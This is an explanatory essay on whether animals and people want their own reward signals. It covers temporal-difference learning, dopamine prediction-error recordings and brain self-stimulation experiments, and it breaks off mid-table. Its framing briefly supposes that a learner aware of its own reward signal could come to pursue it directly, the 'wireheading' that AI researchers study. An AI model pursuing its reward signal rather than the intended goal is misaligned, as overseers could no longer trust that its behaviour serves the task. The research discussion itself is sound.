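# Whether humans and animals want their own reward signals

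## What is a reward signal, and what would count as wanting it?

Humans and other animals learn partly by reinforcement. When an action turns out well, they become more likely to repeat it in similar situations. A rat that gets a food pellet after pressing a lever, for example, will press the lever more often. The reward signal is the quantity in the rat's brain that links the pellet to this change by strengthening the behaviour. It is distinct from the things that can trigger it, such as food, money, praise or the company of friends.

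An animal that learns this way could end up wanting the pellets themselves, or wanting the brain event that reinforced its behavior and treating pellets as a means to it. We can rarely tell which it wants in everyday life, because the pellet and the signal arrive together. They separate when someone stimulates the brain directly with an electrode, takes a drug that acts on the same circuits, or, in a well-known philosophical thought experiment, considers plugging into a machine that supplies perfect experiences. Artificial intelligence researchers use the word *wireheading*, after the electrode's wire, for acting to raise the reward signal directly instead of through the things that normally produce it. The question has practical importance for them because they also train machines by reward.

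### Reward, value and policy

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that drew its first ideas from animal experiments and now influences psychology and neuroscience. A learner acts, its surroundings change, and at each step it receives a reward, which in the theory is a single number. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *value* of a situation or action is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will come from it.

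In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas uses the example of making coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, but grinding the beans almost certainly isn't. Grinding still has a high value because it is a necessary step in getting the coffee. So a learner can work hard for things that carry no reward themselves.

Most versions of the theory also count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

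V = expected total of: reward now + γ × reward one step on + γ² × reward two steps on + …

Gamma lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a pellet three steps away counts for about 0.73 of a pellet now.

Reward often comes long after the action that earned it. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and notices nothing amiss until it reaches a dead end many steps later. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier choice was the mistake, and which thoughts, cues or actions grow stronger when reward arrives.

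Learners also differ in how they use their experience. A *model-free* learner repeats actions that reward has strengthened. A *model-based* learner learns how the world responds to its actions and chooses by predicting outcomes. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, and then eats its fill of pellets somewhere else. A purely model-free rat keeps pressing for a while, because the pellets reinforced pressing. A model-based rat stops, because it predicts that pressing will bring pellets it has no appetite for. Psychologists find both patterns in animals and people, and usually call them habitual and goal-directed behaviour.

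Only a learner that predicts outcomes can treat "more reward signal" as an outcome and steer towards it, but planning ahead doesn't by itself make the signal the goal. Byrnes (2021) points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a model-based learner has no direct access to the rule that generates its rewards. It has only estimates built from experience, which it attaches to whatever it has concepts for, such as food, friendship or a stubbed toe. A learner that understands its own brain well enough may also have a concept of the reward signal, and may come to rate it highly.

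### The prediction error

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, corrects a learner's estimates by comparing each prediction with the next one. Waiting for all the reward to arrive before making corrections would require a very good memory. Haas borrows Sutton's example of a weather forecast. If on Monday you give a 90 per cent chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday you give 60 per cent, you can infer that Monday's forecast was probably too high. You can then lower the estimate you would give on a similar day, without waiting for Saturday.

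The same comparison, applied to reward, gives the *reward prediction error*, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the learner receives on this step, V(now) is the value of the situation it is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the situation it is entering. δ is positive if things go better than the learner predicted, zero if they go as predicted, and negative if they go worse. The learner then adds a fraction of δ, called the learning rate, to V(now).

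Suppose a light is followed by food. The food is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1 for simplicity. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the wait before it is treated as having a value of 0. On the first trial, the light also has a value of 0. When the food arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, there is an error of 0.5 when the light comes on, because the animal moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.5. The error at the food is now 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of the light rises to 0.75.

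| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By the end, the food is as nourishing as before but produces no error. If the experimenter then turns on the light but withholds the food, the error at the usual mealtime is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

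Without an error, the animal learns nothing. Suppose it has finished its training with the light, and the experimenter now presents a sound together with the light before the food. In the standard model, the value of the pair is the sum of the two cues' values, 1 for the light and 0 for the sound. When the food arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the sound's value stays at 0 however many times the experimenter repeats the pairing. If both cues had been new, the first error of 1 would have raised each cue's value by 0.5. As the model predicts, rats trained this way respond to the light as a sign of food and ignore the sound, an effect that psychologists call *blocking*.

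Byrnes suggests that something similar may keep people from wanting their own reward signal. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that an event in her brain predicts the same reward equally well. But because candy already predicts the reward, there is no prediction error left to drive learning, and she may never come to want the brain event itself.

### Dopamine and the error

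Dopamine is a chemical messenger. Most of the neurons that release it are in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres spread widely through areas involved in motivation and action. In the 1980s and 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his laboratory in Fribourg, Switzerland, recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys.

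*Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993) describes one of these experiments, in which two macaques that went without fluid before each session earned drops of apple juice. A light above one of two levers showed which lever to touch, and a separate light signalled when to move. The juice came half a second after a correct touch. The researchers changed the task in stages, so the monkeys had something new to learn each time. While the monkeys were learning, 25 per cent of 76 neurons fired a burst when the juice came. Once the monkeys had mastered each task, only 9 per cent of 163 neurons did, though many still responded to the lights. The monkeys already knew a simpler version of the task, which may be why even the first figure is low. At the time, the researchers took the bursts as a sign that dopamine neurons serve attention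 and motivation.

A few years later, Schultz and two theorists, Dayan and Montague, interpreted the neurons' firing in terms of prediction error. They drew on the laboratory's recordings from a simpler task, in which a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived, as in the top row of the table, where the animal expects nothing and the error at the food is 1. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The burst now came at the light, and the juice drew no response, as in the bottom row. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice would normally have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room had changed at that moment, so the drop makes sense only if the monkey's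 brain held an expectation of juice, including when it was due.

The match goes further than these three results. After training, juice that arrived half a second early or late brought the burst back. When the three researchers ran the temporal-difference algorithm on a simulated task with two cues and a later reward, the error also moved from the reward to the earliest cue, and it dipped sharply on a trial where they left the reward out. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, then followed monkeys through individual learning episodes and found that the neurons' responses changed along with the monkeys' predictions. According to Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, 75 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unexpected food or drink in less than a tenth of a second. The neurons have less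 range for signalling outcomes that are worse than predicted, because a neuron that fires three to five impulses a second at rest can triple its rate but can't drop below zero.

Blocking can distinguish the error account from the idea that dopamine neurons merely stop responding to familiar juice and start responding to any cue paired with it. This is because the blocked cue is paired with juice as often as a cue that the animal learns about. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) reports such a test in monkeys. At first, juice followed picture A but not picture B. The researchers then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs, so the juice was a surprise only after B and Y. When they later showed X and Y alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds for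 Y and zero for X. Eye tracking confirmed that the monkeys had looked at X, but they hadn't learned to expect juice from it.

The neurons behaved the same way. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y and not to X, and none responded to X alone. Firing dropped in 30 of the neurons when no juice followed Y, but in only one when no juice followed X. This is much harder to explain by mere pairing, and is the best reason in these early recordings to take the error account seriously.

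Dopamine firing fits the prediction-error account well but not perfectly. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in rats, but only in a minority of cells. Of 44 neurons, 13 changed their firing significantly with unexpected reward and 7 with its omission. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (2016) mentions an earlier monkey experiment in which 12 per cent of neurons kept responding to fully predicted reward, perhaps because the task was harder and the monkeys were never quite sure they would get the juice. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) describes rat neurons that do the opposite and fire more when reward fails to appear. There are also rival accounts of what dopamine is for. And recordings show only that firing accompanies the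 error, so testing whether it causes learning requires an experiment that controls the neurons.

### What "reward signal" could mean in a brain

The reward in a computer program is a single number that anyone can look up in one place, but in a brain "reward" could refer to at least four things: the rewarding object, the brain's evaluation of that object, the prediction error signaled by dopamine, and the pleasure the animal feels.

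The object is the juice or the pizza. This is what people usually mean by "a reward", but it lies outside the learner and is not intrinsically a signal. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. A programmer can feed a video game's points straight to a learning program, but nature has no such points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, and the animal's own brain has to turn them into something good or bad.

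That step produces the brain's evaluation, which serves as r in the formula. The evaluation depends heavily on the animal's state. A hamburger is worth more to someone who is hungry, and less to a committed vegetarian or someone nervous before an exam. Juechems and Summerfield propose that brains keep track of desired states, such as being fed and hydrated, and that reward is the reduction in distance from them. For a thirsty monkey, this is nearly equivalent to the amount of juice. The two differ more as the monkey fills up, but by then the researcher has usually ended the session, so the difference seldom appears in laboratory data. The evaluation may well have no single location in the brain; r could be shorthand for the joint effect of many systems.

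Natural selection built the innate part of this evaluation over many generations, by favouring animals whose brains treated sugar, warmth and company as good. Each animal's learning starts from that evaluation and adjusts its behaviour to it, so we can't infer what an individual animal wants from the fact that evolution selected for offspring.

The dopamine error is δ, the evaluation corrected for what the animal already expected. Felt pleasure is a conscious experience, distinct from the quantities in the formula, and how it relates to them is an open question. Byrnes thinks feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship with the actual reward signal, and neuroscientists who separate "wanting" a reward from "liking" it have evidence that one can occur without the other.

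If we define the reward signal as whatever drives reinforcement, the juice does not qualify, and pleasure would qualify only if the feeling itself were shown to drive reinforcement. The evaluation and the dopamine error are both candidates. In the theory, the error drives reinforcement directly, and the evaluation is one of the inputs to the error.

It matters which of these a creature is supposed to maximise, because they would lead to different behaviour. An animal that maximised food would keep eating when full, whereas one that maximised its evaluation of food would stop. The difference between the evaluation and the error is less obvious. If a monkey expects ten drops of juice from the outset and gets them, its total evaluation is 10 and its total error is zero. If it gets three drops it didn't expect, both totals are 3. In general, when the errors are added up over a whole episode (with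 γ at 1), the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward the animal received minus the reward it expected at the start. An animal could therefore try to raise that sum by looking for more food or by expecting less. Nobody who says that animals seek reward seems to mean that they seek low expectations, but a creature that wanted its dopamine error would have a reason to. A person who wanted only to feel good would have reason to care about any of these quantities only as causes of that feeling.

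### Tests of wanting

The AI researcher Alex Turner has proposed a test in which a learner chooses between the reward signal without the thing that normally produces it and the thing without the signal. In his example, the learner can either eat pizza and get no reward from it, or get the reward without eating the pizza. By this definition, a learner that reliably chooses the reward is a reward optimiser, whether or not it explicitly thinks about reward.

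The test relies on behaviour that an experimenter could in principle observe, but applying it to people takes some care. Someone asked to imagine pizza without reward will probably imagine pizza that gives no pleasure, and many people would turn that down and take the pleasure by itself. Their choice would be evidence about pleasure, but it would be evidence about the reward signal only if the two were the same thing or rose and fell together.

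People can also choose a reward as a means to something else. A student who allows herself a square of chocolate after every finished page is deliberately reinforcing her own behavior, but her goal is to finish her thesis. Testing whether someone wants the signal for its own sake requires removing whatever else it brings. If the student drops the arrangement once the thesis is done, she wanted the reinforcement only as a means of finishing it.

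Byrnes distinguishes two strengths of desire for reward. A learner with a weak wireheading drive wants "a higher reward, other things equal", while one with a strong drive cares about nothing except getting a higher reward. He thinks almost all humans have the weak drive and not the strong one, since they like to feel good but also care about other things. This assumes that hedonism is a fair guide to wireheading, which he doubts.

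Turner's test falls somewhere between these two. Someone with a weak drive could fail it every time, because she would rather have her pizza with the reward than without it but would keep the pizza if she had to choose. To detect her weak drive, an experimenter would need two options that differ in the reward signal and in nothing else she cares about. To show a strong drive, the experimenter would have to keep increasing what the learner must give up for the signal, and the learner would have to keep choosing the signal. An animal that gives up a meal for the signal has shown that it wanted the signal more than the meal at that moment, but it might still have given up the signal to escape a predator or protect its young.

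Habit is a further complication, and in animals it may be the most serious one. Suppose a rat keeps pressing a lever that stimulates its brain and leaves its food untouched. Turner's definition counts this rat as a reward optimiser, but the rat may be pressing out of habit. If the stimulation acts as a reward signal, each press strengthens the tendency to press, and a model-free learner would keep pressing without any idea of what the lever delivers. To say that the rat *wants* the signal, in the way a person wants a pizza, we would need evidence that it presses because of what it expects to get. For example, it might look for a new route to the stimulation when the old lever stops working, or promptly give up the lever when it has reason to expect something else from it.

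## Do animals give up food and safety for direct stimulation of the brain?

Rats will press a lever thousands of times an hour to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. In some experiments, hungry rats passed up food for the current, and well-fed rats crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach the lever. Psychologists call this self-stimulation, and animals from goldfish to humans do it. The current brings no food, warmth or company, so these experiments come close to offering an animal a reward signal by itself.

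### An electrode in the wrong place

James Olds discovered self-stimulation by accident in late 1953. He had trained as a psychologist and knew little about the brain when he joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes. Olds was aiming for a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking, but according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the electrode in his first rat ended up much further forward.

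Olds let the rat roam and sent a brief pulse into its brain whenever it came near a particular corner. Researchers at Yale had recently found places in the brain where animals avoided stimulation, so he more or less expected this rat to avoid the corner, but it kept coming back. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's own account of what happened next. At first he thought the rat was just curious. On the second day he gave it a small pulse for every step towards a different corner, and it got there within five minutes. He could steer it to almost any spot in the box this way. In a T-shaped maze, the rat learned to turn right when only right turns brought stimulation, and later, with some guidance, to turn left when he reversed the rule.

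That rat died before the tests were over, and nobody could examine its brain. An X-ray suggested that the electrode tip was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that no one confirmed this. Other scientists had already been stimulating the same regions in awake animals for years. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in cats and made them purr at 3. Those 3 were in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds later found that rats pressed fastest. Norgren thinks they missed the effect because they were studying convulsions and had no training in the psychology of learning.

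To measure the effect, Milner built a box with a lever that switched on the current. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn to press the lever, and then pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One pulse given without a lever press was enough to start it pressing again. Olds and Milner published the results from a larger group of rats in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

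### Thousands of presses an hour

Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described the behaviour in much more detail. A pair of fine silver wires, bare only at the tips, ran through the rat's skull to the chosen site. Each step on a pedal delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and step again to get more. The pedal was below the only opening in the box, so even rats that got no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour while looking out. After that, they pressed it about five times an hour or fewer. A rat with its electrode in a rewarding site pressed it 200 or more times in the first hour.

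Such sites turned out to be common. In one early experiment Olds placed 76 electrodes more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided stimulation at 11. The other 29 had no effect on what they did. How fast a rat pressed depended greatly on where the electrode was:

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
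| Lower midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| No stimulation, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |

Rats press more than once a second for stimulation at the back of the hypothalamus. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a mid-1960s review from Olds's department at the University of Michigan, gives a higher rate, 10,000 presses an hour, for the lateral hypothalamus.

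These rates are a poor guide to how much the rats wanted the current. Olds found that pressing usually began at 20 or 30 microamperes and often rose as he increased the current, presumably because a stronger current reaches cells further from the electrode's tip. A site where rats press slowly may have fewer reward cells within range. We also can't compare these rates with rates of pressing for food, since a rat has to stop and eat each pellet.

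Some critics suspected that the rats didn't want the current, and that it set off something like a seizure that forced the paw down. Olds answered them with a maze experiment. One group of hungry rats ran the maze for food, and another equally hungry group ran it for stimulation at a pedal in the goal box. The second group learned almost as quickly and ended up just as fast. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. A forced movement can't explain why the rats ran faster each day towards a current they had last felt the day before.

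### Do rats press until they starve?

Some of the evidence fits the popular story that a rat with access to the lever presses it until it starves to death. Olds withheld food from his first rat for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. He stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at that point every time and never reached the food.

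Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus also pressed for stimulation until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate when it woke. How much rats pressed also depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access all day, which suggests that it had had enough.

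The claim about starvation depends mainly on experiments in which rats could eat only at certain times. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested food-deprived rats that could also press for current. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, cites this work and a similar experiment from 1984 for the finding that rats will keep pressing for brief, intense stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus even when they miss their only chance to eat that day, which would eventually starve them if they did it every day.

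But the feeding schedule makes a great difference. A rat that misses its one mealtime can't make up for it later. If food is always within reach, a rat can press the lever for hours, eat when it gets hungry enough, and go back to pressing. Valenstein and Beer reported in 1964 that rats with round-the-clock access to both food and stimulation ate enough to maintain their weight. The two results are compatible. They suggest that a rat can choose strong stimulation over a meal at a given moment and that it doesn't plan around a mealtime that is about to end, but not that it loses interest in food when it has a lever.

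Delay may help explain why a rat chooses stimulation over food. The next pulse is half a second away, while the rat has to walk to the food and chew it, and animals value delayed rewards less. The rat makes this small choice thousands of times, rather than choosing once between a lifetime of stimulation and a lifetime of meals. If it chooses the stimulation each time, it goes hungry without ever having preferred starvation.

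### Measuring stimulation against sugar and effort

Peter Shizgal and his colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal found a better measure of stimulation's appeal than counting presses. They made rats choose between stimulation and something else, and changed one of the two until the rats switched their choice.

In one experiment, Shizgal and Kent Conover gave rats a choice between a sugar solution and a train of pulses to the lateral hypothalamus. The rats chose the sugar when the pulses were weak. They also chose it when the pulses were somewhat stronger, even though they had worked quite vigorously for pulses of that strength when no sugar was available. Above a certain strength, they switched and chose the stimulation every time.

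The researchers then tested whether the two rewards add up. They adjusted a train of pulses until a rat liked it as much as a squirt of sugar solution, then offered the rat a choice between the pulses alone and the pulses with sugar. Five of six rats preferred the combination. Shizgal concludes that the brain converts sugar and stimulation into a common currency, a single quantity that would let a rat compare and combine very different rewards.

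The next two experiments tested where in this process the electrode acts. First, the researchers deprived rats of sodium, which greatly increased how much they valued salty water but had no visible effect on the value of stimulation. Then they let a large amount of sugar solution collect in the rats' guts. The sugar lost much of its appeal, and some rats came to dislike it, while the value of stimulation fell much less or not at all. If the current had reproduced the experience of tasting sugar, the value of stimulation should have fallen sharply too. The brain seems to adjust the value of a taste for what the body needs before the electrode adds its signal. In the prediction-error formula, the current behaves like an addition to r, the brain's evaluation, without the usual adjustment for need.

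This would explain why a rat doesn't get full of stimulation in the hypothalamus. Eating lowers the value of the next bite because the gut sends signals to the brain, but no organ sends similar signals in response to electric current.

Cost matters as well as strength. Shizgal uses a rule from the study of animal choice, in which a rat divides its time according to what each activity pays:

share of time on the lever = payoff from the lever ÷ (payoff from the lever + payoff from everything else)

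The payoff is the intensity of each reward multiplied by how often it comes. Suppose a train of pulses has an intensity of 6 and comes once a minute, while grooming, exploring and resting have a combined payoff of 2. The rat spends 6/(6 + 2), or 75 per cent, of its time on the lever. If the experimenter requires three times as many presses per train, and the rat presses no faster, the lever's payoff falls to 2 and the rat's time on it to 50 per cent.

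Rats generally take less stimulation when each reward requires more lever presses. But when the lever is their only source of food, they press more as the requirement rises, and they maintain their weight over a wide range of requirements. When both rewards require many presses, rats keep up their food intake rather than their intake of stimulation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that stimulation simply overpowers an animal's other interests.

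In *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013) plot how vigorously a rat works for brain stimulation against the strength of the stimulation and the work needed to get it. The resulting surface looks like a mountainside, highest where the stimulation is strong and takes little work to get. They use it to find out how a drug or a brain injury changes reward seeking. A rat that has stopped pressing may be getting a weaker signal from each pulse, or it may find the pressing more of a burden. The press rate can be the same in both cases, but the mountain shifts along a different axis in each.

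Shizgal interprets these findings to mean that the rat learns from the current that the lever delivers something valuable, but "it cannot determine what that something is". An experiment by Green and Rachlin supports this view. When one good takes more work to get, an animal will switch to another only if the second serves the same purpose. Rats hardly switch between dry food and water, but they readily switched between stimulation and either one. If the rats had recognised stimulation as a particular reward, such as the taste of food, it should have replaced food better than it replaced water.

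### Stimulation and punishment

A hungry animal that skips a meal may not notice what it is losing. Pain is harder to overlook, so several researchers have required animals to take electric shocks to get brain stimulation.

Olds used a box with a lever at each end and a metal grid across the middle. A rat could stimulate its brain three times at one lever, and then had to cross the grid to get three more pulses at the other. Olds increased the shock from the grid until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for stimulation tolerated much stronger shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

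An electrode excites whatever cells lie within about half a millimetre of its tip, so we can't tell from these results which neurons the rats were working to stimulate. Optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons fire with light, is more precise. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* reports that mice quickly learned to press a lever that activated these dopamine neurons. The three mice tested with the levers swapped all changed their preference.

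*Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015) tested whether mice would keep stimulating their own brains if they were punished for it. The mice could activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and all of them readily learned to do so. When each stimulation came with a mild shock to the feet, some mice stopped and others carried on. Those that carried on had more active neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps to weigh up options, and reducing activity in that region reduced their self-stimulation. The researchers treat the persistent mice as a model of addiction, but the mice that stopped are equally useful as evidence that a reward signal doesn't have to take over an animal's behaviour.

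The most detailed evidence on whether animals will accept punishment for brain stimulation comes from fruit flies. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* (2023), Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues bred flies in which red light activates about 130 dopamine neurons, most of which signal reward. They exposed hungry flies to one odour alone and to a second odour with the light. The flies then chose between the two odours in a T-shaped tube, with 90-volt shocks every five seconds on the side with the light-paired odour.

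About half the light-trained flies went to the electrified side, whether the test lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Flies that had learned to associate the odour with sugar increasingly avoided that side as the test went on. Without shocks, most of the light-trained flies would have gone to the odour, so an even split means that the shocks roughly cancelled out its attraction. In a second test, around half still approached, including flies that had already experienced the electrified side.

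The same training led hungry flies to neglect food. They strongly preferred the odour with plain paper to the other odour with dried sugar. Flies that had learned about sugar divided evenly between the two, and untrained flies went to the sugar.

Jovanoski and colleagues traced this effect to dopamine neurons that supply two zones of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about odours. Activating smaller subsets of those neurons produced little or no memory and no resistance to shock, and activating a neighbouring group alone taught the flies nothing. The researchers suggest that natural rewards such as sugar and water each activate a few different neurons in this set, whereas the light activates many at once and gives the fly a larger reward than any it would meet in nature.

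The shocks may also be an imperfect measure of how much the flies wanted the stimulation. After the researchers activated the neurons for two minutes with no odour present, the flies were worse at avoiding shock in general. The effect was still present ten minutes later but gone within an hour. Two minutes with sugar had no such effect. Stimulation also made hungry flies less interested in sugar, as if they had already eaten. So some of the flies' apparent determination came from a reduced response to shock and hunger, rather than from a desire for stimulation.

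The same doubt applies to Olds's grid, because his rats stimulated themselves just before each crossing. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* mentions that rewarding stimulation near the olfactory cortex seemed to relieve pain or anxiety, but stimulation at some rewarding sites in the hypothalamus did not. Pain relief therefore can't fully explain self-stimulation, but it could still have inflated the estimate that the drive to self-stimulate was twice as strong as hunger.

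### What is the animal after?

All of this could still be habit. The usual test for habit is to let the animal have its fill of the reward first, but this is hard to do with stimulation because rats never seem to get enough at the best sites. However, other evidence suggests that they expect something when they press.

Shizgal describes a rat waiting behind a barrier at the start of a runway, with a lever at the far end that has previously delivered stimulation. A few pulses of stimulation while it waits make it frantic. It tries to climb the barrier, and when the barrier opens it sprints to the lever. If the experimenter then disconnects the lever, within a few trials the rat gets the same pulses but sniffs around, lies down and yawns. The rat runs when it has reason to expect more stimulation at the lever, and the pulses alone don't force it to.

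This isn't conclusive, because a simple habit could also fade over a few unrewarded trials. But it is harder to explain why a habit would depend on both the pulses in the start box and a working lever. Shizgal's explanation is that a large recent reward boosts the rat's expectation of more of the same, which it can't do if the rat has no such expectation.

That explanation fits an odd result with thirsty rats. In experiments by two groups, in 1964 and 1982, rats given a choice between water and stimulation chose stimulation only if they had just received some free pulses. Their thirst and the two rewards were the same either way. Olds's rats did set off promptly through the maze each morning without a free pulse, so the attraction doesn't vanish overnight, but they had no water or food to choose instead. When there is a strong alternative, the preference for stimulation may depend on having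 just had some, much as a bowl of peanuts is easy to leave alone until the first handful.

A rat that chooses the lever over sugar may or may not be after the reward signal itself. The rats don't quite face the choice in Turner's pizza test, because the sugar also produces a reward signal. They choose the larger of two signals. An animal that cared only about signals would do this, but so would an animal that cared about good food and took the lever to be an excellent source of something like it.

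There is some evidence for the second reading. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that started eating when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate, and going without food often made the rats stimulate themselves much more. In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (1980), Rolls, Burton and Mora found neurons in the monkey hypothalamus that responded both to rewarding stimulation and, when the monkey was hungry, to food. At such sites the current may feel a little like getting food. But the overlap is only partial. Thompson describes later work in which Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found sites that produced only eating, sites that produced only drinking and a fairly wide region that produced only self-stimulation. Shizgal's rats also still sought stimulation when their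 guts were full of sugar.

Whichever reading is right, the rat has no concept of a signal in its brain. It knows about a lever, a place in a maze or a corner of a box, and its brain has come to value these as it would a spot where food keeps turning up. The rat can't tell from its experience that the usual link between reward and nourishment has broken. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about creatures that understand where their rewards come from, which might or might not still want the lever after recognising it as a trick.

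We don't know whether the rat enjoys the stimulation. Newspapers announced a "pleasure area" in 1954, but Shizgal thinks it is unsafe to infer enjoyment from how hard an animal works, because much of what controls behaviour, in people too, never reaches awareness. A signal could keep an animal pressing the lever without producing any feeling.

It is also unclear whether the current acts as the brain's evaluation or as its prediction error. If it adds to the evaluation, the rat should come to predict it, and the value of the lever should level off. If each pulse forces the error to be positive, however much the rat expects, the value should keep climbing. Olds's rats pressed at a steady rate for months, which is consistent with both possibilities. The value may have levelled off, or it may have kept climbing while the rats were already pressing as fast as they could.

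## Is the dopamine signal something an animal wants, or only what teaches it?

A signal can strengthen an action without being what the animal is trying to get. When a hungry rat presses a lever and a pellet drops, a burst of dopamine may make the rat more likely to press again, but it could still be pressing to get the pellet. Similarly, someone learning French would practise in vain if her brain didn't change, but she doesn't practise in order to change her brain.

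Rats and mice will work to activate their dopamine neurons even without getting food, which seems to be evidence against the view that dopamine only teaches. But many of these experiments make the neurons fire faster than they normally do. A rat might want a large artificial burst but have little interest in a natural one.

### Two tests of what an animal is pressing for

Psychologists usually test for habit by devaluing the outcome. They may let a rat eat its fill of the pellets it has been pressing a lever for, or let it eat some away from the lever and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill and puts it off the pellets. With the injection method, a control rat gets the same injection hours after eating, so it doesn't link the illness to the pellets. Both rats then return to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, so the rat that was put off them has to rely on what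 it already knows and can't learn during the test that pressing brings something it now dislikes. If it still presses as much as the control rat, it is pressing out of habit.

A different test, Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, suits brain stimulation better because it doesn't require making the rat dislike the reward. It measures what the rat expects. The rat learns that one sound comes before pellets and another before some other reward. Separately, it learns to press one lever for pellets and a second lever for the other reward. The researcher then plays the sounds while both levers are available but neither delivers a reward.

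The rat has never pressed a lever in response to either sound, so it can't have a habit of doing it. If the pellet sound makes it press the pellet lever in particular, the sound must have made it think of pellets. If the sound had become generally exciting, the rat would press both levers more.

### Twenty pulses a second and fifty

*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used the transfer test to find out what rats expect from dopamine stimulation. In 11 rats, light made dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fire. Six rats received one-second trains of light at 20 pulses a second (20 Hz), and five received them at 50 Hz. These neurons normally fire at 10 to 20 Hz for about half a second when something unexpected happens, so the 20 Hz train was close to the natural rate but lasted longer. The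 50 Hz train was well above the natural rate but typical of self-stimulation experiments.

For ten days, the rats heard clicks and white noise, two minutes at a time. Sucrose pellets arrived at random moments during one sound, and stimulation during the other. The rats then had eight days with the levers, one for pellets and one for stimulation. Every press produced a reward on the first two days, but later each reward took an average of five presses, and finally ten.

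The 20 Hz rats pressed readily for stimulation when every press delivered it. They didn't keep this up when stimulation required more presses, although they kept working for pellets. The 50 Hz rats worked hard for both stimulation and pellets.

In the transfer test, the pellet sound made both groups press the pellet lever more. The sound that had come with stimulation had no reliable effect on the 20 Hz rats. In the 50 Hz rats, it increased presses on the stimulation lever but not on the pellet lever.

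| | 20 Hz | 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Rats in the lever and transfer tests | 6 | 5 |
| Work when each reward took 5 or 10 presses | Much less than for pellets | Comparable to pellets |
| Effect of the stimulation sound | No reliable increase on either lever | More pressing on the stimulation lever |
| Dopamine release, compared with a food pellet | Smaller and shorter | Similar in size but shorter |

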